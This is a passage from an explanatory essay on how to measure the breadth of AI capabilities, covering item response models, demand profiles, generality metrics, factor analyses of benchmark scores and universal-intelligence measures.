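| Total | 27% | 58% |

Each ability is divided into parts with their own weights. Within reasoning, for example, induction counts for 4%, deduction and theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) for 2% each, and planning and adaptation for 1% each. The scheme specifies tasks but has no fixed set of test items, so evaluators judge whether a system can do the tasks using whatever tests they think best, and could reach different scores. The paper also has a small inconsistency, since its detailed table gives GPT-5 4% for working memory, which would make the total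 57%.

The paper weights the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but other weights would change the result a lot. If long-term memory storage counted for half of the score and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32%. Adding the scores also understates the effect of a missing ability. A system that could never store new information could still score 90%, but might be useless for any job that has to be learned over several weeks. The gap would be visible only in the ten separate scores.

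Another objection is that the paper relies on a theory of human intelligence. The paper defends this choice on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators shouldn't assume that abilities are related in AI systems as they are in humans. For instance, people who can solve calculus problems can almost always remember a conversation from yesterday, but GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory storage show that this doesn't hold for AI.

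### Item response models

A composite needs a score from every model on every test. This is a problem for comparisons over several years, because evaluators rarely run old models on new benchmarks, and new models get almost everything right on old ones. Item response models, which come from educational testing, can compare models that have taken different tests. They estimate the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, using

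p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − h))).

Here p is the chance of a correct answer or the expected score on a benchmark, a is the model's ability, and h is the difficulty. This is the curve used earlier to explain saturation, with an added slope k. The larger k is, the faster the score rises with ability. The formula can be rearranged to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(a − h),

so a score shows how far a model's ability is above or below the difficulty of the benchmark.

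Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with k = 1. An old model took only the easy one and scored 50%. A new model took only the hard one and scored 73%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one.

1. Set the old model's ability at 0. It scored 50%, so the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 0.
2. A score of 88% is about 2 units above the difficulty, so the third model's ability is 2.
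3. A score of 27% is about 1 unit below the difficulty, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3.
4. A score of 73% is about 1 unit above the difficulty, so the new model's ability is 4.

The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although they have no benchmark in common. The formula also predicts the missing results, about 98% for the new model on the easy benchmark and about 5% for the old model on the hard one.

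The comparison depends on the third model. Suppose its developer had trained it on questions from the easy benchmark, inflating its score from 88% to 95%. Its estimated ability would be 2.9, the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 3.9, and the new model's estimated ability would rise to 4.9, even though the new model was not tested on the easy benchmark.

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method. Because many models link the benchmarks and the method fits all the results at once, a single inflated score has less effect than in the example. Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, because developers may publish only their best scores. Epoch warns that the index could still overestimate models whose developers have optimised them for particular benchmarks, and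 notes some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value, and the value can shift as new results come in, even if the model's own results stay the same.

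Epoch's index seems to depend little on the exact choice of benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with a measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, replaced Epoch's index with Artificial Analysis's as a check. Two of the effects it tested kept the same direction, although the second index was available for only 55% of the 18,574 papers.

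A single ability estimate, however, says little about breadth. Write x_i = 1 if a system solves item i and x_i = 0 if it doesn't. With k = 1 for every item, the logarithm of the probability of a whole set of results is

Σ [x_i(a − h_i) − ln(1 + e^(a − h_i))].

The results affect the estimate of ability, a, only through the term a·Σ x_i, which depends on how many items the system solved, not which ones. Systems A and B each solve 8 of the same 20 cells, so this model gives them the same ability. If the slopes differ, items with steeper slopes count for more, but the estimate is still a single number.

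Epoch publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with 160 overall. A model gets a value for a domain only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that domain's benchmarks, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Epoch notes that highly specialised models may get a low overall value despite being very capable in their own field.

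### Success plotted against difficulty

The first comparison of A and B used the generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which directly measures the pattern that an overall ability estimate hides. The metric requires a difficulty for each item but no results from other systems. Capability Ψ is the area under ψ(h), the curve of success against difficulty, and generality is 1/S, where S is the spread.

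To see how compact the curve is, take the average difficulty of the items the system solves,

H = M / Ψ, where M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh.

A system that solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it has its successes spread evenly between 0 and Ψ. Their average difficulty is then exactly Ψ/2, and 2H − Ψ is zero. Any gap among the easier items, made up for by successes on harder ones, raises H. The spread S turns this excess into a quantity with the same units as difficulty:

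S = √((2H − Ψ)·Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²).

The table compares systems A and B with two other systems of the same capability.

| Pattern of success over five levels | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of levels 1 and 2 (system B) | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| All of level 1 and a quarter of the rest (system A) | 2 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 40% of every level | 2 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| Only levels 4 and 5 | 2 | 3.46 | 0.29 |

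The metric doesn't use domains, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide how to group the items. But for the same reason, it can't identify a specialist. For example, a system might solve level 1 everywhere, level 2 only in chess endgames, level 3 only in algebra, level 4 only in translation and level 5 only in programming. It would have the same curve as system A, and therefore the same generality, although its harder successes come from four different domains.

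Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested the metric on people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were designed for and failed easy ones that followed another pattern. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and a normalised form of generality was only 0.03, so people who solved more mazes weren't noticeably more consistent on the easy ones.

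Scores for capability and generality can depend heavily on how the evaluator measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by the size of their petals and sepals. One way to measure a flower's difficulty is to count how many of the flowers most similar to it belong to other species. Another is to count the steps a decision tree needs to classify it. Both the most capable program and the most general one changed with the measure used.

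Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They note that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. But they define generality in two ways, which would lead to different conclusions about which system is more general. They first define it as average performance across a range of tasks, which is the same for systems A and B. Later they argue that an average can't distinguish systems with different difficulty curves, and propose a measure of spread that can.

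### Demand profiles

A difficulty scale doesn't show why an item is hard. One question may require a long chain of reasoning and another an obscure fact. Zhou and colleagues rate each item on each kind of demand, then estimate how much of each a model can handle. They first posted the work in March 2025, and Nature published it in April 2026.

There are 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how much material it contains, which can make the item harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

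To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item of level l. Almost everyone can therefore solve a level 1 item, but only about one person in 1,000 can solve a level 4 item. The researchers haven't calibrated the scales against human results, and one of their own examples suggests that they need to. They say that the Sally–Anne test may be at level 4 for understanding other minds, but most school-age children pass it. The test requires someone to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it.

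The method has four steps.

1. Write a rubric for each scale that describes every level, with three example items per level.
2. Have a language model apply the rubrics to every item. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which makes 289,944 ratings.
3. Run the model under evaluation on the items. For each scale, keep only items on which no other demand has a higher level, and fit a curve of success against level.
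4. Take the level at which the curve falls to 50% as the model's ability on that scale. The 18 abilities form its profile.

Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating 50 items per scale themselves, with three people rating each item. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where scores above 0.7 generally count as good agreement.

An ability estimated in this way should stay the same when the mixture of items changes. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. If an evaluator repeated the 699 level 5 items 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 4.3. The 1,000 easy trials in the navigation example would likewise leave the agent's estimated ability unchanged. Adding new models doesn't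 change existing profiles either, because each profile uses only one model's results, whereas Epoch fits all models together.

Comparing a model's profile with an item's demands can explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Yet its accuracy varies greatly across four benchmarks that are all described as tests of reasoning.

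| Benchmark | Demands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | low on all three kinds of reasoning | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | higher on reasoning | 61.8% |
| GPQA | lower on reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but high on scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | around level 4, and sometimes 5, on reasoning | 13.3% |

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check construct validity. They expected a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure and to place low demands on other abilities. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but it covered a wide range of levels only for attention, because the model has to find the relevant figures in a patient's notes.

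To test whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models to estimate the chance that the model would solve an item, given the item's ratings. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every item.

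The AUROC averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. A language model trained on the full text of the items did equally well on familiar tasks and scored 0.79 on new tasks, but its score fell much further on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also close to observed success rates, differing by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

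These results support the demand ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the predictor learned from the ratings and the model's earlier successes and failures, not from the 18 estimated abilities. Zhou and colleagues had also removed items with doubtful answers, as well as about 12% of the rest, on which two AI graders didn't clearly agree. The ratings might predict success less well on tasks like these, which are common in ordinary work.

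The battery used for these profiles contains only text. It also has few good items at level 5 or above, so estimates for the strongest models rely on extending the curve beyond the data. The best model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now several generations old. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, but some curves are much steeper than others, so two models with an ability of 4 on different scales could differ greatly in how reliably they handle level 2.

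### Profiles matched to work

A profile shows which of two systems is more capable only if one is at least as good as the other on every scale. Otherwise, comparing them again requires weights. In their August 2026 report, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues take these weights from people who do the work.

In one survey, 410 employees in six fields, including warehousing, programming and customer service, each chose the five most important of 18 work activities. For each activity, they then designed a "robot helper" by selecting five mental abilities and dividing 100 points among them.

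The researchers also profiled six AI systems with 19,535 items from existing benchmarks, using their own set of abilities and rubrics. In their model, a system has a margin on each ability that an item requires:

margin = capability − demand.

The model combines the margins, then uses the logistic curve to convert the result into a chance of success. Suppose an item requires two abilities, and a system has a margin of +3 on one and −1 on the other. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the model uses the average margin, +1, and the chance of success is 73%. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, it uses −1, and the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can be adjusted between these extremes.

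They then rate a system's suitability for an activity with a weighted mean of its capabilities θ_k:

suitability = (Σ w_k θ_k^p)^(1/p).

The weights w_k come from the employees, and p determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The report uses p = 0, which gives the geometric mean. Systems A and B illustrate the effect of p if their levels in the four domains (5, 1, 1 and 1 for A, and 2 in each for B) are treated as capabilities with equal weights.

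| Value of p | Type of mean | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary average | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 1.5 | 2 |
| towards −∞ | lowest capability | 1 | 2 |

A lower p therefore rewards breadth. But if chess endgames carry 70% of the weight for an activity and the others carry 10% each, the geometric mean is 3.1 for A and 2 for B. The specialist, A, is then the better choice, even though the geometric mean penalises uneven profiles.

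The geometric mean also limits the errors that arise if the ability scales use different units. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in one ability is as demanding as level 4 in another. If a scale's unit is wrong by some factor, the error multiplies every system's suitability for a given activity by the same amount, so the systems' ranking for that activity stays the same. Comparisons between activities can still be wrong, because the scale's weight varies from one activity to another.

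The six systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families, and the activities relied on mostly the same core abilities. This suggests that for many office tasks, the choice between leading models matters less than whether the task depends on an ability they all lack.

The suitability score doesn't show whether a system can do an activity, because employees rated how important each ability is to the activity, not how much of that ability it requires. Even if an activity demanded more than any current system can manage, one system would still rank first. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to choose what to try out, and don't treat it as a probability of success.

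The profiles are also less detailed than the list of 18 abilities suggests. Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities because the two language models that rated the items gave conflicting ratings for those two. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because items that demanded a lot of one ability usually demanded a lot of the others in its group. Every ability in a group gets the same estimate, so the profile can't show whether a system is strong in one and weak in another.

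## Do correlated benchmark scores show that models are broad?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

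Correlated benchmark scores show only that models that score higher than others on one test tend to score higher on other tests too. This pattern can have several causes, so it doesn't establish that models have a single general ability. Nor does it show that a high-scoring model is broad, because scores can be correlated even if every model fails in some domain.

### Three models and three tests

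Researchers often use principal component analysis to reduce a table of scores to a few dimensions. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

| Model | Algebra | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Y | 60 | 50 | 70 |
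| Z | 80 | 70 | 60 |

Subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts the tests on the same scale. X then scores −1 on all three tests, Y scores 0, 0 and 1, and Z scores 1, 1 and 0. To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply each model's two scores, add up the products, and divide by 2 (the number of models minus one). The correlation is 1 between algebra and programming, and 0.5 between translation and either of the other two.

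Algebra and programming have identical standardised scores, so they get the same weight, a, in the first component. If translation has weight b, and λ is the component's variance, the weights satisfy

2a + 0.5b = λa and a + b = λb.

The second equation gives a = (λ − 1)b. Substituting this into the first gives (λ − 2)(λ − 1) = 0.5, so λ is (3 ± √3)/2, or about 2.37 and 0.63. Each test has a variance of 1, for a total of 3. The first component therefore explains 2.37/3, or 79%, of the variation, and the second explains the other 21%.

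The weights in the first component are 0.63 each for algebra and programming and 0.46 for translation, so it is close to an overall average. The second component contrasts translation with the other two tests, and Y scores highest on it. There is no third component, because three models can differ in at most two independent directions. Tables with few models therefore look simpler than they might with more models.

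Factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, is similar but separates the factors that several tests share from whatever is specific to one test. Researchers often decide how many factors or components to keep by comparing them with those found in random tables of the same size.

### How many dimensions researchers have found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The factors were only moderately correlated. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning and worse on language modelling, so improving one ability may weaken another. The sample was small and the factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

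Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in studies of people, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave similar results. However, nine of the twelve tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and all twelve used only text. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the tests' similarity may have made the general factor look stronger.

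In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. Models score highly on this second component if they are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

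Several studies from 2026 also report a dominant dimension, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds one in tests of creativity. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the cells were filled. They therefore calculated the explained variation on small parts of the table without gaps, one of which appears below.

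| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
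| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% by one factor |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 | 78% by one component, 91% by two |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% by one component |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different methods and different mixtures of tests. Zhu's 96 "models" also include the same model at different reasoning settings.

The number of dimensions a study finds depends partly on its rule for keeping them. Zhu's second component had a variance of 0.91, below the 1.57 expected from random data, so Zhu kept only the first. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used more permissive rules and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor results to unmet preconditions of the method, such as a sufficiently diverse set of tests.

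### Spearman's and Thomson's explanations

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a single ability, g, that contributes to performance on every test. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any general ability, if each test draws on many small, independent abilities and the tests share some of them.

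A simple version of Thomson's argument gives the size of the correlation. Suppose every small ability has a variance of 1 and a test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. One test uses n₁ abilities, another uses n₂, and they have c in common. The covariance of the two scores is c and their standard deviations are √n₁ and √n₂, so the correlation is

r = c / √(n₁n₂).

If there are 100 abilities and each test uses 73 of them at random, two tests share about 53 on average. Their correlation is then about 53/73, or 0.73, which is the average that Ilić and Gignac found. With twelve tests that all correlate equally, the first component's share is

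(1 + 11r)/12,

or about 75% for r = 0.73. A hundred unrelated abilities can therefore produce a first component as large as those in the table above.

Krakauer notes that g-factors from independently constructed sets of human tests correlate above 0.95. This doesn't decide between Spearman's explanation and the other one. In the example, the total scores of two sets of twelve tests would also correlate highly, at about 0.97, because each set uses nearly all of the abilities many times.

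The two explanations do make different predictions about training and new tests. If Spearman's explanation holds for AI models, raising a model's general ability improves its scores on every test that depends on that ability. If Thomson's holds, training one small ability helps only on the tests that use it. A new test might use none of the 100 abilities, in which case a model's high scores on the old tests would not predict its score on the new one.

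### Scale, release dates and developer effort

Epoch AI describes two similar possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on many at once because customers want models that can do everything. Scores would then rise together even if the tests had no abilities in common.

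Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though training on such data might still improve performance on other tasks. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

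Scale also makes scores rise together. Ruan and colleagues found that, within families of similarly trained models, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. This fits both Spearman's and Thomson's explanations, since more computation could improve one general ability or many separate ones.

Newer models usually have more computation, better data and better training methods, so benchmark scores will correlate strongly in a table that covers many years. Epoch AI gives the example of its data on METR's time horizons, which covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

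Krakauer and Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the score that a model's release date would predict. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the first of three factors fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks share. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. A dominant dimension remained in both studies, so release dates probably explain only part of it. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are often better for reasons unrelated to the choice of tests.

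Preparation for particular tests can have the opposite effect and hide a similarity between models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two math tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings disagreed when researchers tested the models as they were, but became much more consistent after every model had trained on the type of task in each test. Part of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect how familiar each model is with a task.

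### Different names for similar tests

A long list of benchmarks may cover fewer abilities than their names suggest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then checked whether results agreed more within groups than between them.

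Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers to individual questions from pairs of benchmarks, using either one estimated ability for both or a separate one for each. Separate abilities improved the AUROC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. Treating knowledge and reasoning as a single ability therefore hurt predictions no more than treating two reasoning benchmarks as measuring the same ability.

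The method can detect large differences. Some safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests graded by a language model.

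Desai and colleagues point out that their method doesn't remove the effect of a general improvement in models. Knowledge and reasoning could be distinct abilities that developers have improved together. Whether or not they are distinct, high scores on both are weaker evidence of breadth than they seem, because in this group of models one score largely predicts the other.

### Adding a chess engine

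A factor describes how the systems in a table differ, so adding a system can change it. Suppose a chess engine that can't do algebra, programming or translation joins models X, Y and Z and scores 0 on all three tests. The first component's share rises from 79% to 95%, because the engine scores below the other systems by a similar amount on every test. The table now looks more one-dimensional, even though the new system is very narrow.

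If the example also includes a chess test, X might score 10, Y 20, Z 30 and the engine 100. Chess and algebra scores then have a correlation of 1 among the three language models, but −0.76 when the engine is included. The first component still explains about 90% of the variation, but chess now has the opposite sign from the other tests, so the component separates the language models from the chess engine. A high percentage alone therefore doesn't show that there is a general ability.

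| Systems and tests | Share of the first component | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z on three tests | 79% | all positive |
| The same, plus a chess engine | 95% | all positive |
| The same, plus a chess engine and a chess test | 90% | chess has the opposite sign |

A factor is calculated from differences between models, so a single model has no factor. A model's position on a factor only shows how it compares with the other models in the table.

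The factor also doesn't measure how difficult the tasks are or how well the models do them. If X, Y and Z had scored 5, 7 and 6 on translation instead of 50, 70 and 60, every correlation would be the same. The factor would look just as general, but no model would be able to translate reliably. A test that every model fails completely has no variation and drops out of the analysis, so the analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share. Similarly, if every model mastered every domain equally well, they would all be broad, but there would be no factor because their scores wouldn't vary.

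### When the models or tests change

Some general factors are stable when researchers remove part of the data. *AGC-Bench* reports that its creativity factor explained 81.4% of the variation after the researchers dropped story writing, almost the same share as before. The factor also remained stable across repeated random subsets of 60 of the 83 models. Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

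The first component's stability can depend on a single benchmark. Krakauer added models in order of release and measured how much the component's direction, which is determined by its weights, changed each time. With four benchmarks, no new model changed the direction by more than 0.57 degrees. After Krakauer included the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, adding DeepSeek V3 changed it by 6.4 degrees. The original four benchmarks had not shown this difference between models.

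Krakauer also analysed different periods separately. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models had become more specialised as developers began to train them for reasoning, but four models are too few to confirm this, and saturated tests could also lower the percentage.

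Another of Krakauer's arguments for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component from the scores on five tests, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations, averaging −0.24. But the tests had almost equal weights in that component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even if no model is specialised. The pattern of individual correlations could still be informative. For example, the remainders for GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition problems, had a positive correlation of 0.59.

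Predicting missing scores is a more practical way to test whether a few dimensions are enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest. Their predictions were most accurate when they used two dimensions, which gave a median error of 4.6 points. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older models' results and five known scores for each new model, with a median error of 4.8 points. The method also worked on two independent collections of scores.

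Zhu used a similar test to see whether benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use add anything to a general score. These benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in them, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods, while methods based on decision trees did better with the average. A single number may miss some useful information even when the usual rules support only one factor.

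Accurately predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others can save evaluators a lot of testing. But this requires other models' earlier scores on that benchmark, and a new kind of task has none. A ranking of models can also stay stable while their performance drops. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on reworded benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks may still compare models reasonably well, but overestimate how well the models perform and generalise.

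## Is breadth a property of the system or of the test?

Evaluators measure a system's breadth across a chosen set of domains, so choosing different domains can change the result even if the system stays the same. One argument is that breadth is therefore a property of the test. Another is that it is a property of the system, because some systems can learn new tasks and others can't. Breadth can also be treated as a relation between a system and a declared range of tasks.

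### One chess domain or four

In the earlier example, system A solves all five levels in chess endgames but only level 1 in algebra, translation and programming, while system B solves levels 1 and 2 in all four domains. Suppose the evaluator splits chess endgames into pawn endings, rook endings, queen endings, and endings with bishops and knights. There are now seven domains and 35 cells. A solves all 20 chess cells and one in each of the other three domains, while B solves two in each of the seven domains.

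| Division of the tasks | Cells | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four domains | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Chess endgames split into four | 35 | 23 | 14 |
| Translation split into four languages | 35 | 11 | 14 |

If chess is split into k domains, A solves 5k + 3 cells and B solves 2k + 6, so A leads whenever k is greater than 1, even though neither system has changed. An evaluator can make either system look broader by choosing which domain to divide. Each division is defensible, because chess books treat rook endings and pawn endings as separate subjects, and a translator from Finnish usually can't translate from Korean.

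The division into domains, like the weights in a profile, affects a comparison only when each system is better than the other at something. Statements about "every domain" also depend on the division. B reaches level 2 in every domain in all three rows of the table, but only because the example assumes that B is equally good at everything within a domain. If B's level 2 in translation came from doing well in French and badly in Finnish, splitting translation by language would show that B falls below level 2 in Finnish.

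### All possible tasks

An evaluator cannot avoid the choice by counting every possible task equally, and the no-free-lunch theorems show why. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search methods in 1997.

Suppose three objects are each labelled 0 or 1. A learner sees that the first label is 1 and has to predict the other two, which could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Predicting 11 gets 0, 1, 1 and 2 labels right in these four cases, an average of one. Predicting 00 gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 right, which also averages one, as does every other rule. When all labellings count equally, the first label doesn't help predict the other two, so no way of learning beats guessing.

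When performance is averaged over all possible tasks with equal weight, no system is broader than any other, so a difference in breadth appears only after someone gives some tasks more weight.

Nearly all of the tasks in such an average are worthless, however. With a thousand objects instead of three, almost every labelling is a random list with no pattern to learn. Tasks that people care about tend to have regularities, so a sensible measure would give regular tasks more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007, which they called universal intelligence:

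Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the system, V(π, μ) is how well it does in environment μ, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program can produce. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, and each extra bit halves the weight of μ in the sum. Simple environments therefore count most, and the formula doesn't require a list of domains.

But the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs it. A language with built-in chess commands needs only a short program to produce a chess environment. The table shows the effect on two tasks. System A scores 1 on chess and 0.2 on translation, and system B scores 0.4 on both.

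| Reference machine | Chess program | Translation program | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to chess | 2 bits | 6 bits | 0.253 | 0.106 |
| Suited to translation | 6 bits | 2 bits | 0.066 | 0.106 |

The choice of machine can greatly change a task's weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, because program length is an exponent. A program four bits shorter gives its task 16 times the weight. For many other purposes the choice hardly matters, because program lengths on any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, and a few bits are negligible in a long program.

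Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that for any strategy a computer can follow, there is a reference machine on which that strategy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. A machine will do this if by far the shortest program on it produces a world that rewards only that strategy. An agent that is optimal on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

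Evaluators could reject such machines as contrived and agree on an ordinary one. That would make their scores comparable, but no formal definition of "ordinary" would show that they had agreed on the right machine. The measure is also hard to apply because no program can compute K for every environment. *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) describes attempts to approximate the measure by generating programs at random. This method rarely produces complex tasks, one approximation needed a hundred thousand environments, and random programs don't necessarily resemble any real-world problem.

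### Distances between domains

Evaluators could avoid counting near-identical domains twice if they could measure how much two domains have in common. Pereyda and Holder try to measure this by representing each test as a point in space. A test's distance from the origin is its complexity, and the distance between two tests is their dissimilarity.

To measure complexity, they train neural networks of many sizes on a test and record the smallest network that reaches each level of performance. The area under the resulting curve is the complexity. To measure dissimilarity, they mix two tests in varying proportions, with a share p from one and 1 − p from the other, and train a network on each mixture. If the tests require similar skills, performance on the mixtures should stay close to a straight line between the network's performance on each test alone. The dissimilarity is the area between the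 line and the observed curve:

D = ∫ |V_observed(p) − V_line(p)| dp, from p = 0 to 1.

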